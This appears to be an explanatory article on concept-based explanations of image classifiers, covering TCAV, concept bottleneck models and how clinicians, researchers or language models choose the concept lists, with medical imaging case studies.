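# Validating concept lists in concept-based explanations of image models

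## Concepts, concept vectors and the sensitivity score

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence that describes an image model's behaviour in terms of concepts. A *concept* is any property that people can recognise and name in an image, such as stripes, the colour red or the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for on a skin lesion. These methods take a trained model and a list of concepts, and estimate how much the model's predictions depend on each concept. Developers use them to find out whether a classifier relies on features that experts consider relevant or on a shortcut, such as the ink markings and plasters that appear in some photographs of skin cancer.

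Much of the literature builds on one method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). TCAV takes a few dozen example images per concept and returns a number between 0 and 1.

### Activations and heatmaps

The image classifiers discussed here are neural networks, chains of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The first list holds the pixel values, and the last holds one output per class, called a logit. The numbers in between are the *activations*. If a layer produces 1,000 activations for an image, we can picture the image as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The activations contain the information that separates zebras from horses, but none of them is labeled with a concept such as "stripes".

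An older family of methods avoids the problem by explaining predictions in terms of pixels. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours each pixel according to its influence on the prediction, but it does not show what the model detects there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph that a model classifies as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the head, around the black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether the colour, the shape or both mattered. In another example, a model estimates people's ages, and the heatmaps for three faces of very different ages mark the same region, the eyes. The paper's own analysis traced the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest to heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs.

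Each heatmap also explains only one image, so someone who wants to know whether ears matter for the class "cat" has to look through many maps and form an impression. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists the questions a user would rather ask about a model: whether the "human" concept mattered, whether it mattered more than another concept, and whether the answer holds for every prediction of the same class.

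### From example images to a vector

In TCAV, the analyst defines a concept with example images rather than words. They collect images that show the concept (for "striped", photographs of striped objects) and a *negative set* to contrast them with, usually random images. Together, these make up the *probe set*. The images need not come from the model's training data, and the concept need not be one of the model's classes. Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to study the class "dumbbell", and found that "arms" mattered more to the prediction than the other concepts they tried. In the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, Li advises using more than 50 images.

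The analyst then picks a layer, runs both sets of images through the network and records the activations at that layer. Next, the analyst trains a linear classifier, such as a logistic regression or a support vector machine, to separate the two sets of activations. The boundary between them is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a straight line when the layer has more than two activations. The *concept activation vector* (CAV) is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept's examples.

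Suppose a layer has only two activations and the trained classifier has the weights 3 and 4. A linear classifier's weight vector is perpendicular to its boundary, so dividing it by its length, 5 (the square root of 9 + 16), gives the concept vector v = (0.6, 0.8). Moving an image's activations in that direction makes the classifier score them as more like those of the striped examples.

A concept's vector and score depend on the choice of layer. Kim and colleagues measured how well their classifiers separated various concepts at each layer of a standard network. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the later layers.

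The concept vector also depends on the choice of negative set. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the vector changes with the random images the analyst draws. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, call the negative distribution "rather arbitrary" and warn that the vector can depend on it strongly. This is easy to forget because the concept's name doesn't mention the negative images.

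### From the vector to a score

The vector describes a direction inside the network. To connect it with a prediction, TCAV cuts the network in two at the chosen layer. Write a(x) for the activations that the first part produces from an image x, and h for the second part, which turns activations into the output for one class, say "zebra". The *sensitivity* of that output to the concept is the rate at which it changes when the activations take a tiny step ε along v:

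S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h is a list with one entry per activation, giving the rate at which the class output rises as that activation rises. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. As Li explains, the sign of S depends only on the angle between the gradient and the concept vector. S is positive when the angle is below 90 degrees, so a small step towards "striped" raises the output for "zebra", and negative when the angle is above 90 degrees, so the step lowers it.

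The analyst computes S for every available image of the class and reports the share with S above zero. That share is the *TCAV score*. Here is the calculation for five zebra images and the vector v = (0.6, 0.8):

| Image | Gradient | Calculation | S | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.12 − 0.08 | 0.04 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 | no |
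| 4 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 − 0.4 | −0.1 | no |
| 5 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 | yes |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.6. A small step towards "striped" would therefore raise the zebra output for 60% of these zebra images. Because the score is a proportion, it is easy to misread as meaning that stripes account for 60% of the prediction.

The standard score keeps only the sign of each sensitivity, so image 2 counts as much as image 5, although its sensitivity is fifty times smaller. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that takes size into account. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) read scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 as a mostly positive, neutral and mostly negative influence. They show that when a concept hardly matters, its sensitivities are close to zero and trivial noise in the vector flips their signs. In the example, a different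 draw of negative images might have produced the vector (0.8, 0.6), about 16 degrees away. Image 4 would then have a sensitivity of 0.1 instead of −0.1, and the score would be 0.8. Kim and colleagues guard against such flukes by repeating the procedure with fresh random images and applying a significance test.

A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because the score counts only positive sensitivities and treats negative ones the same as zero. The concept may be evidence against the class, or it may make no difference.

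The derivative is also strictly local. Mucsányi and colleagues describe TCAV as replacing the second part of the network with a linear approximation around each image. The result holds only for a tiny step from the image, so the score does not measure how the prediction would change if the zebra lost its stripes altogether.

### Relative concept vectors

Using random images for contrast can make a concept vector too general. A vector that separates striped objects from random photographs may mostly reflect strong texture in general, in which case "dotted" would yield a similar vector. Kim and colleagues found that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often produce vectors that are far from perpendicular.

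Their remedy is the *relative* concept vector. The analyst trains the classifier to separate examples of one concept from examples of another, and the resulting vector points from the second concept toward the first. With three textures, such as striped, dotted and meshed, the analyst trains a classifier for each one against the other two combined. Kim and colleagues used relative vectors in many of their experiments, including those on zebras and on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

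Changing the negative set changes what the score means. A high score for "striped" against "dotted" indicates that moving from dots towards stripes favours the zebra class. This can be because the model treats stripes as evidence for zebras or because it treats dots as evidence against them. Reversing the vector flips the sign of every sensitivity, so if the score for stripes against dots were 0.6, the score for dots against stripes would be 0.4 (provided no sensitivity is exactly zero). A reader who sees only the label "striped" cannot tell which negative set was used.

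### Building the concepts into the model

TCAV tests a finished model, whereas the main alternative builds the concept list into the model from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed two-stage networks. The first stage, g, predicts a value for every concept on the list. The second, f, predicts the answer from those values alone, so the model's output for an image x is f(g(x)).

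One of their models grades arthritis in knee X-rays by first estimating ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. Another identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Users can correct individual values. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value, and the grade changes accordingly.

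The bottleneck models were about as accurate as standard networks. On the X-rays, the best versions made slightly smaller errors than a standard network (a root-mean-square error of 0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the best version misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

Koh and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers to recover the same concepts from the standard networks, much as an analyst does when computing a concept vector. For the birds, these classifiers were wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. A network that never had to learn a concept may represent it poorly, and any later test for the concept depends on that representation.

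The original bottleneck models need a label for every concept on every training image, and the concept list must be ready before training begins. A TCAV user, by contrast, can think of a new concept later and test it with 50 pictures. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that newer variants don't need the full set of labels. A subtler weakness, also described there, is that the predicted concept values can carry extra information about the image, and the second stage may learn to rely on this leaked information instead of the concepts. The values then no longer mean what their names suggest, and correcting one of them may not have the expected effect.

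### Naming, encoding and use

Both approaches depend on the list. TCAV scores only the concepts that someone thought to include, and scores computed one concept at a time do not show whether the model also relies on others. If nobody lists "ruler", a melanoma classifier that relies on the rulers in clinical photographs can still receive sensible scores for colour and border. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a brain disease. Sex, age and income may all score highly while the model also relies on a genuine biological marker that is not on the list.

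Three questions about a listed concept are easy to confuse: whether it is well named, whether the model encodes it, and whether the model uses it.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) observe in *Explaining Explainability* that analysts label a concept vector with the name of its probe set, and so assume that the name describes the vector completely and accurately. If many of the striped examples in a probe set are also red, the vector may represent both properties, in which case the sensitivity score for "striped" would include an unknown contribution from "red".

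A concept is encoded if the activations contain information about it. Researchers test this by measuring the concept's *decodability*, or how well a classifier can recover it from the activations, usually using the linear classifier's accuracy on images it has not seen. Nicolson and colleagues put the typical figure at 80 to 95%. However, high accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many classifiers can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions, and accuracy alone does not show which of these directions, if any, affects the output. Testing this requires changing the activations and checking whether the prediction changes.

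Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested a network that counts objects in simple synthetic images. In the final layers, a linear classifier could read the total count from the activations at an object's position with more than 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the count was much harder to read, but the same replacement did change the answer. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports a similar gap between encoding and use in medical models. A patient's sex was the most strongly encoded of 24 attributes, scoring 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it contributed essentially nothing to the prediction of medical findings.

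In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept classifier's accuracy as a measure of whether a model encodes a concept, and TCAV's sensitivities as a measure of whether the model uses it. This is reasonable up to a point, because a sensitivity measures how a tiny change affects the output. But Rane and colleagues found a case where scores based on concept vectors stayed high for an artefact the model could not have learned to rely on. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without the dark frame of a microscope lens, then added the frame to some of the melanoma images used for testing.

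Rane and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between artefact and disease in the test images. If most of the pictures with a lens frame show melanomas, a vector that separates them from the rest will point partly towards melanoma, and a step along it can raise the melanoma output whether or not the frame matters. The score then correctly measures sensitivity to the vector, but not to the lens frame it is named after. Researchers therefore have to establish that a vector matches its name before they can tell whether the model uses the named concept.

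## Who writes the concept list

Researchers have to choose the concepts before they can test a model for them. They usually come up with the concepts themselves, ask clinicians, or take them from published diagnostic criteria or from text such as medical reports and language model output.

| Source | Who decides | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The analyst, or whoever labelled the data set the analyst uses | Small where labels or pictures already exist | Specialist signs, and anything without labels |
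| Clinicians in discussion | A few specialists | Specialists' time, mostly for marking example images | Features with no known link to the disease |
| Published criteria | Professional bodies and textbook authors | An expert's labels on every image | Artefacts, and signs too rare to supply examples |
| Reports and language models | The report writers or the language model, within limits the researcher sets | Very small per concept | Whatever nobody writes about, and whatever the researcher filters out |

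### Researchers and the labels at hand

Researchers who study everyday photographs rarely need to consult anyone. They can collect pictures from a search engine, as Kim and colleagues did for "arms", or use a data set that already has concept labels. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) describes several such data sets, including one of 11,788 bird photographs with 312 yes-or-no attributes and another of 63,305 images covering 1,197 visual concepts. The paper points out that no established vocabulary exists for such pictures, so the data set's creators choose the attributes at their own discretion. Researchers who use the data set inherit that choice.

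This does little harm when the concept is "striped", which anyone can check. Labelling medical images takes expertise, so labelled medical data sets are scarce and most cover a single disease. Two that researchers often use for skin lesions, PH² and derm7pt, contain 200 and 1,011 images, each with seven attributes related to melanoma.

The available labels can determine which concepts are on the list. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) say they selected the datasets PH² and derm7pt because both have concept labels. But derm7pt has no labels for asymmetry, so they could test that concept only on the 200 images of PH², even though they call it the most important factor in one standard rule for recognising melanoma. PH² does not distinguish regular from irregular streaks, although regular streaks suggest a harmless lesion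 and irregular ones suggest melanoma.

The argument for letting researchers choose the concepts is that it is fast. An analyst who suspects that a model relies on rulers in the images can test the idea the same day, without medical training.

### Clinicians in discussion

Researchers can also ask specialists which concepts to test. Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) did this in *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* for networks that predict three biomarkers: the estrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and the protein HER2. Doctors use these biomarkers to choose a treatment, and laboratories normally measure them with special stains. The networks predict them from patches of routinely stained tissue about a millimetre wide.

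The team discussed known or likely links between tissue features and biomarkers with breast pathologists, and settled on six concepts:

- high-grade carcinoma
- low-grade carcinoma
- invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of tumour whose cells often grow in lines
- ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the cancer cells are still confined to the milk ducts
- desmoplasia, a fibrous reaction in the tissue next to the tumour
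- tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, which are immune cells inside the tumour

For each concept, the team sampled at least 100 patches from regions that pathologists had marked on 45 slides. The negative set came from ten batches of 500 random patches. They trained 20 linear classifiers per concept and computed TCAV scores on 500 patches of each biomarker status.

The scores largely matched what pathologists already knew. Low-grade carcinoma favoured an ER-positive prediction, and immune cells favoured an ER-negative one. For PR, low-grade and lobular carcinoma, carcinoma in situ and desmoplasia were more strongly associated with positive predictions, and high-grade carcinoma with negative ones. Low-grade and lobular carcinoma were more strongly associated with HER2-negative predictions.

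The networks could have failed this test, so passing it is informative. But the pathologists had picked features they already linked to the biomarkers, and TCAV could not find any others. In a second analysis in the same study, the team grouped tumour patches into 25 clusters by visual similarity, and five pathologists described ten patches from each cluster without seeing the networks' predictions. Their descriptions included fatty tissue, mucus outside the cells and a sieve-like (cribriform) growth pattern, none of which was among the six concepts.

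The networks mostly classified patches from mucus-producing tumours as ER-negative and PR-negative, but published studies find that most of these tumours are positive for both. Gamble and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples and that staining varies in such tissue. A developer who looked only at the six concepts would not have noticed the problem.

Gamble and colleagues defend clinician-chosen concepts as one half of a method that also uses clustering to suggest new hypotheses. They also warn that people tend to "see" and describe the features they already know. The warning applies to the clustering too, because pathologists had to describe the clusters in words.

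### Published criteria and professional vocabularies

Where a profession has agreed on its diagnostic signs, researchers can use those as concepts. Lucieri and colleagues took their definitions from a consensus conference on dermoscopy, the examination of skin lesions under magnification. Their list includes pigment networks (grids of brown lines), streaks, dots and globules, the blue-whitish veil, and regression structures (pale areas or fine grey-blue dots). Several of these have both a harmless and a suspicious form.

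They tested a publicly available network that classifies lesions as moles, melanomas or seborrheic keratoses, which are benign growths. With concept vectors trained on derm7pt, the scores agreed with textbook dermatology. Typical pigment networks, regular streaks and regular dots and globules favoured the mole class, while their irregular forms, regression structures and the blue-whitish veil counted against it. The pattern reversed for melanoma. With PH², many of the concept classifiers did little better than ones trained on random labels, and the team dropped those with an accuracy below 55%.

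Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses disease-related concepts correctly, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They used only the moles and melanomas in derm7pt, and suspicious signs are more common in melanomas. A vector trained on "irregular streaks" may therefore point partly towards melanoma itself, as happened with the lens frame in Rane and colleagues' experiment. Consistent with this, the scores for seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth, resembled those for melanoma. Lucieri and colleagues instead explain the resemblance by saying that these growths can contain similar structures.

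Daneshjou and colleagues wanted a vocabulary for skin disease in general, since criteria for melanoma are of little use for eczema or acne. Dermatologists already learn standard terms for describing lesions to one another. Two dermatologists, with five and six years of experience, consulted a widely used textbook and drew up a list of 48 terms before reviewing the images. Both had to approve every term. The list includes "plaque" (a raised area more than a centimetre across), "ulcer" and "scale".

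One dermatologist then labelled 3,230 images from online atlases and 656 from a second collection. A colleague who reviewed 323 of the atlas images accepted 97.6% of the labels. Two more dermatologists labelled 956 images from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. The 94% is hard to interpret because it may count terms that both people left unticked. The reviewed images had about three labels each out of a possible 48, so someone who ticked nothing would have agreed on about 93% of the terms.

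Two dermatologists had approved the vocabulary, but the team could use fewer than half of the terms in its experiments. Only 22 had at least 50 images in the atlas collection, which is roughly where the accuracy of the concept classifiers stopped improving. The team dropped "blue" and "gray", which had five images each, although Lucieri and colleagues list blue and grey-blue structures among the signs of melanoma.

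All 48 terms describe skin. None covers rulers, ink, hair or plasters, which limits what the list can explain. In one experiment, Daneshjou and colleagues used an algorithm to find which concepts, if added or removed, would correct a model's misdiagnoses. For one malignant lesion that the model had classified as benign, the algorithm returned visible blood vessels, ulceration and fragile tissue, which are plausible signs of cancer. But if the model had gone wrong because the photograph lacked a ruler, the algorithm would still have returned skin terms.

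The cost of expert labels also limits how many lists of this kind exist. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 studies of tissue-image models. It found that concept-based methods remain underused because reference labels are expensive and experts disagree about them.

### Reports and language models

Defining concepts in text avoids the labelling. Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler (2024), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts*, started with 174 findings from PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays with annotated reports. They then asked ChatGPT which visual attributes appear on X-rays of an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. The answers brought the list to 192 concepts.

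Adding a concept to the list takes one line of text and no example images, because the method relies on a vision-language model, which represents images and the sentences that describe them in one shared space. The researchers encode the phrase "An image of chest xray with" followed by the finding, and subtract the encoding of the same phrase followed by "No Finding". The difference, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector. Two small networks translate between the shared space and the activations of the classifier under study.

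It is less clear whether ChatGPT adds much to a medical list. For an enlarged heart, it suggested an enlarged cardiac silhouette, a heart that is wide relative to the chest, prominent lung vessels, fluid around the lungs and signs of heart failure. The first two largely describe the same thing, and all five are textbook signs. A language model trained on medical writing will tend to repeat what doctors already believe, so it makes the list easier to produce but probably not much more original.

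Sadashivaiah and colleagues compared their explanations with features that radiologists had listed for an earlier study. On one standard network, the main feature of an enlarged heart was among the top five concepts for 97% of images. For fluid around the lungs, the top five contained on average 46% of the two main features. Before computing the scores, they added any of the radiologists' features that were missing from the concept list, so these figures show how highly the method ranks those features but not whether PadChest and ChatGPT would have supplied them.

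*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves humans out of the naming. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, proposes attributes for each class in an image data set. Its suggestions for "golden retriever" included "floppy ears" and "friendly expression". A second model then tries to find and outline each attribute in the images. The system keeps an attribute as a concept if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and the marked regions overlap sufficiently with the object. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, this left 3,602 concepts, far more than a panel of experts could discuss.

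Fifty-eight participants rated concept sets for ten ImageNet classes on a ten-point scale. The average scores were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit to the class. Elisha and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the lists are useful to human auditors.

Participants rated how well the concepts matched a class, which does not show that a model uses those concepts. If a classifier recognised huskies by the snow around them, a list with "blue eyes" and "thick fur" would still deserve high marks because it describes huskies well. In pathology, Innani and colleagues use "causability" for whether an explanation makes clinical sense to an expert and "causal validity" for whether the highlighted feature influences the prediction, and an explanation can have either without the other.

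Elisha and colleagues test influence separately, by revealing or masking concepts in an image and measuring the effect on the prediction. Their concepts did better on these tests than those from three earlier automatic methods. But the overlap filter makes it hard for "snow" to get onto the list for huskies, because snow covers very little of the dog. They hope that using concepts people recognise will keep background artefacts out of explanations. If the model relies on the background, this would mislead an auditor, because the explanation would look sensible while the model was still using the snow. They also warn that the lists may inherit social biases from the language model.

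### An expert's list against an automatic one

Few studies compare an expert's list directly with an automatic one. The most detailed attempt comes from a group in Edinburgh that built two concept bottleneck models for chest X-rays, ClinicXAI and XpertXAI.

In *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024) describe an early version of ClinicXAI. They used 2,374 X-rays with written reports, half of them from patients with signs of lung cancer. One consultant radiologist read 100 reports and marked the phrases that would support a diagnosis. This gave 28 concepts, 24 indicating cancer and four indicating a healthy scan. Software then labelled the whole data set by searching every report for these phrases, ignoring negative mentions such as "no nodule".

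The 28-concept model's highest-scoring concept was correct only 27.3% of the time. After the radiologist merged the phrases into six groups (mass, nodule, three kinds of irregularity in different parts of the chest, and "unremarkable"), this rose to 97.1%. Some of that gain comes from having fewer options, particularly as half the scans were healthy and "unremarkable" covers all of those. But the model's F1 score for diagnosis, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, also rose from 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for a standard network.

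Several of the phrases name the disease instead of a visible sign, even though a radiologist wrote them. The "mass" group includes "lung cancer", "carcinoma" and "tumor", and one of the irregularity groups consists entirely of terms for cancer that has spread. The model may therefore have learned "mass" partly from reports that mention only the diagnosis, which would make "mass" a partly circular explanation for a cancer diagnosis.

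The 2024 experiments compared the model with heatmaps and a report-writing chatbot, but not with an automatic concept list. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) made that comparison in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, where they developed XpertXAI using 35,893 pairs of X-rays and reports, 80% of them for training. XpertXAI covers healthy scans and five conditions: lung cancer, pneumonia, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. One consultant radiologist supplied its list of 17 concepts in about 20 minutes. They compared it with XCBs, another bottleneck model, which extracts its own concepts from the reports without an expert.

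The team tried three kinds of classifier for XpertXAI's second stage, which turns concepts into a diagnosis. On 3,590 test X-rays, the F1 scores for the diagnosis were as follows:

| Model | Concept list | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI, decision tree | Radiologist | 0.866 |
| XCBs | Automatic | 0.792 |
| XpertXAI, support vector machine | Radiologist | 0.782 |
| Standard network | None | 0.740 |
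| XpertXAI, small neural network | Radiologist | 0.688 |

The best model used the radiologist's list, but that list did slightly worse than the automatic one when the second stage was a support vector machine, and much worse when it was a small neural network. The choice of second stage mattered at least as much as who wrote the concepts, so the experiment does not isolate the value of expertise.

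XpertXAI also did better at naming the findings in each report, with an F1 score of 0.842 against 0.799 for XCBs. The comparison favored the expert list because the researchers defined the correct findings using the radiologist's own phrases, which XpertXAI had trained on and XCBs had not. They also counted XpertXAI's top two concepts but the top five from XCBs, which gave XCBs more chances to name something wrong. The F1 score reported for XCBs is higher than the average of their published precision and recall, 0.721, which is impossible if all three figures were averaged in the same way. Recalculating F1 from the published precision and recall gives about 0.82 for XpertXAI and 0.70 for XCBs. This gap is wider, but the expert list's advantage still applies.

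Finally, a radiologist scored the explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). XpertXAI scored 3 on all the healthy scans and most of the cancerous ones. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on cancerous scans but did worse on healthy ones, where it tended to report findings that were not there. In one case it correctly identified a mass but also falsely reported consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with fluid. Consolidation is also on the radiologist's list, so the error was in detection, not in the automatic vocabulary.

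The paper calls both the person who grouped the concepts and the person who judged the explanations "our expert radiologist". If they are the same person, XpertXAI's high marks partly reflect a radiologist's approval of their own terms. A radiologist also judged explanations only for lung cancer, although Rafferty and colleagues present the model as extending to the other four diseases.

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) cites XpertXAI in support of radiologist-defined phrases, and argues that automatic concepts often lack clinical grounding and a stable meaning. The argument is reasonable, but XpertXAI is only modest evidence for it.

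### What experts can and cannot settle

Experts have the best claim to decide what a medical concept means. "Irregular hilum" is useful in an explanation because radiologists know where to look and what counts as irregular, and they can tell when the model is wrong. Experts also know which findings would change a patient's treatment. Their help need not take long. XpertXAI's list took 20 minutes, though that speed depended on having a written report for every image. SkinCon had no such reports, so a dermatologist had to label thousands of images by hand.

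Testing a familiar concept can have a surprising result, so the main objection to an expert's list, that it checks what medicine already believes, is not quite fair. When Daneshjou and colleagues built a bottleneck model from their 22 skin terms, "scar" counted as evidence against cancer. They had reason to question this, since recurrent skin cancers can appear next to the scar from an earlier operation, and they suspected that their data contained too few such cases.

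The objection is stronger for concepts missing from the list. Daneshjou and colleagues cite earlier work in which models for detecting a collapsed lung were more likely to miss the condition when the X-ray showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. XpertXAI's list has two concepts for a collapsed lung, "absent lung markings" and "irregular diaphragm", and neither refers to a drain. If the network learned to infer absent lung markings from the presence of a drain, its explanation would still seem medically sound. Patients with an untreated collapsed lung would be at risk because they don't have a drain yet. Rulers and dark corners in skin images could mislead a model in the same way, as could the pen marks, folds and scanner traces that Innani and colleagues identify in tissue slides.

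One option is for clinicians to name the signs of disease and researchers to name the likely artefacts. For each sign, the clinicians would write down in advance whether it should raise or lower the prediction. The researchers would expect artefacts to have no effect, so any clear effect would be a reason to inspect the model. Artefacts are easy to add, since a researcher can label rulers without a dermatologist's help.

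The work of writing the list should not be divided too strictly by job title. The radiologists whose features Sadashivaiah and colleagues used had listed "pacemaker" and "older patients" as secondary findings for an enlarged heart. Neither is a change in the heart's shape, and a model could use either as a shortcut. Clinicians evidently notice such things, and they often know why a ruler or a drain is in the picture. Researchers know other things, such as which hospital supplied the images of which disease. It may work better to ask both groups what the model should look at and what else tends to appear in images of sick patients.

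Some concepts will be both medically relevant and possible shortcuts for the model. A scar can be part of the disease or a trace of its treatment, and a pacemaker is real evidence about the heart but can also let the model predict disease without assessing the heart itself. The expected effect of these concepts depends on the model's purpose. A model meant to find undiagnosed heart disease should work without relying on a pacemaker.

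None of the studies described here compared a divided list with one written only by experts. The argument for a divided list is based on what the existing lists left out. A divided list would still miss any concept that neither group thought of, so some researchers use software to search the network for candidate concepts.

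## How clinicians and researchers name concepts differently

Clinicians and machine-learning researchers may name different things in the same medical image. A researcher may use only the label "polyp" where an endoscopist wants to describe the polyp's surface. A researcher may also record a sign as present where a pathologist would grade it. Clinicians also tie signs to particular stages of a disease, and researchers have more reason to watch for artefacts.

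No published study appears to have given clinicians and researchers the same model and compared the names they chose. The evidence for these differences is therefore indirect, and comes from studies in which clinicians commented on a finished list of concepts or people named what a model had already learned.

### Coarse and fine concepts

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tested a network that sorts endoscopy images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. They ran TCAV with two concepts, "polyp" and "instrument". For each concept, they made 20 pairs of example and negative sets, with 45 images in each set. They balanced the sets so that neither concept would influence the other's vector.

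The TCAV score for "polyp" was 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones. "Instrument" had no significant effect on either class. The polyp result is not very informative, because every abnormal image in this test contained a polyp and no normal image did. The network had also learned to classify four other conditions as abnormal, including ulcerative colitis and haemorrhoids, but the list had no concepts for them.

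The instrument result made medical sense to the team, since instruments appear in images of both healthy and diseased tissue. But when they pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.3% on abnormal images and rose from 94.9% to 96.7% on normal ones. The network had partly learned to associate instruments with healthy tissue, which TCAV had not detected.

Storås and colleagues suggest that TCAV may have estimated the concept's direction poorly. The name may also have been too broad. They also tried concept relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through individual channels of the network. It linked instruments marked with the number 20 to the abnormal class, although the pasted instruments had pushed predictions towards normal. If different instruments have opposite effects, a single vector for all of them could show no effect. An endoscopist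 or a researcher could have split the concept, but only after noticing that the instruments differed in a way that affected the network's predictions.

Five gastroenterologists then filled in a questionnaire about the explanations. Three were positive about the TCAV scores and two were negative. One thought the scores were useful for checking that the model attends to the right patterns, another thought they gave too little information, and a third wondered how accurate they would be with more concepts. One participant did not want explanations during procedures and thought they would be more useful to scientists.

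In their discussion, Storås and colleagues propose finer concepts for the surface structure of polyps, which could help doctors characterise a polyp faster. They want gastroenterologists to help choose any further concepts. However, most participants wanted explanations to be as simple as possible, and a longer list of concepts makes them more complicated. How fine a concept should be therefore depends on its use. "Polyp" may be enough for checking a model that only detects polyps, but not for one that has to distinguish between types of polyp.

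All five gastroenterologists already knew about machine learning, and the study asked them to judge explanations rather than list concepts. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about which concepts a typical endoscopist would choose.

### Signs that belong to a stage

A clinician and a researcher can also agree on a concept's name but disagree about when the concept should count toward a diagnosis. This happened when Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy from retinal photographs on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). Doctors grade an eye by signs such as microaneurysms or scars from laser treatment, and different signs are prominent at different levels.

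At level 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors use at that level and low for one they do not use. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected. So did a sign that Kim and colleagues abbreviate as HMA and describe as aneurysms, although it is more common at level 2. The model also often graded level 1 images as level 2. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

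A list that only marked HMA as relevant to diabetic retinopathy would not have revealed a problem here. To capture the doctor's objection, the list needs to state the expected effect of each sign at each disease level.

The link between the score and the grading error is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. Taken alone, a high score for HMA at level 1 suggests that the sign makes the model grade more eyes as mild, which is the opposite of the error they observed. The score fits the error only if HMA raises the output for level 2 even more, which the level 1 score does not measure.

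### Graded concepts

TCAV treats a concept as present or absent, but many medical findings come in degrees. Innani and colleagues include mitotic figures (dividing cells) among the typical concepts for tissue images. Pathologists count these cells, so a probe set that only separates tissue with them from tissue without them leaves out the count.

Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the two sets with measurements. They had trained a network to tell tumour from normal tissue in small patches of lymph node. They took their concepts from a standard grading system for breast cancer, in which larger cell nuclei lead to a higher grade. Using outlines of nuclei made by other researchers, they calculated the average area of the nuclei in each of 300 patches of breast tissue.

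To find the vector, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the measurement c from the activations a(x):

c ≈ v · a(x)

The fit finds the v that minimizes the squared differences between the predicted and measured values. The resulting *regression concept vector* points in the direction of larger nuclei. The analyst then computes the sensitivity S of the tumour output to this vector, as in TCAV.

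The ordinary TCAV score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so Graziani and colleagues proposed a second score:

Br = R² × (mean of S ÷ standard deviation of S)

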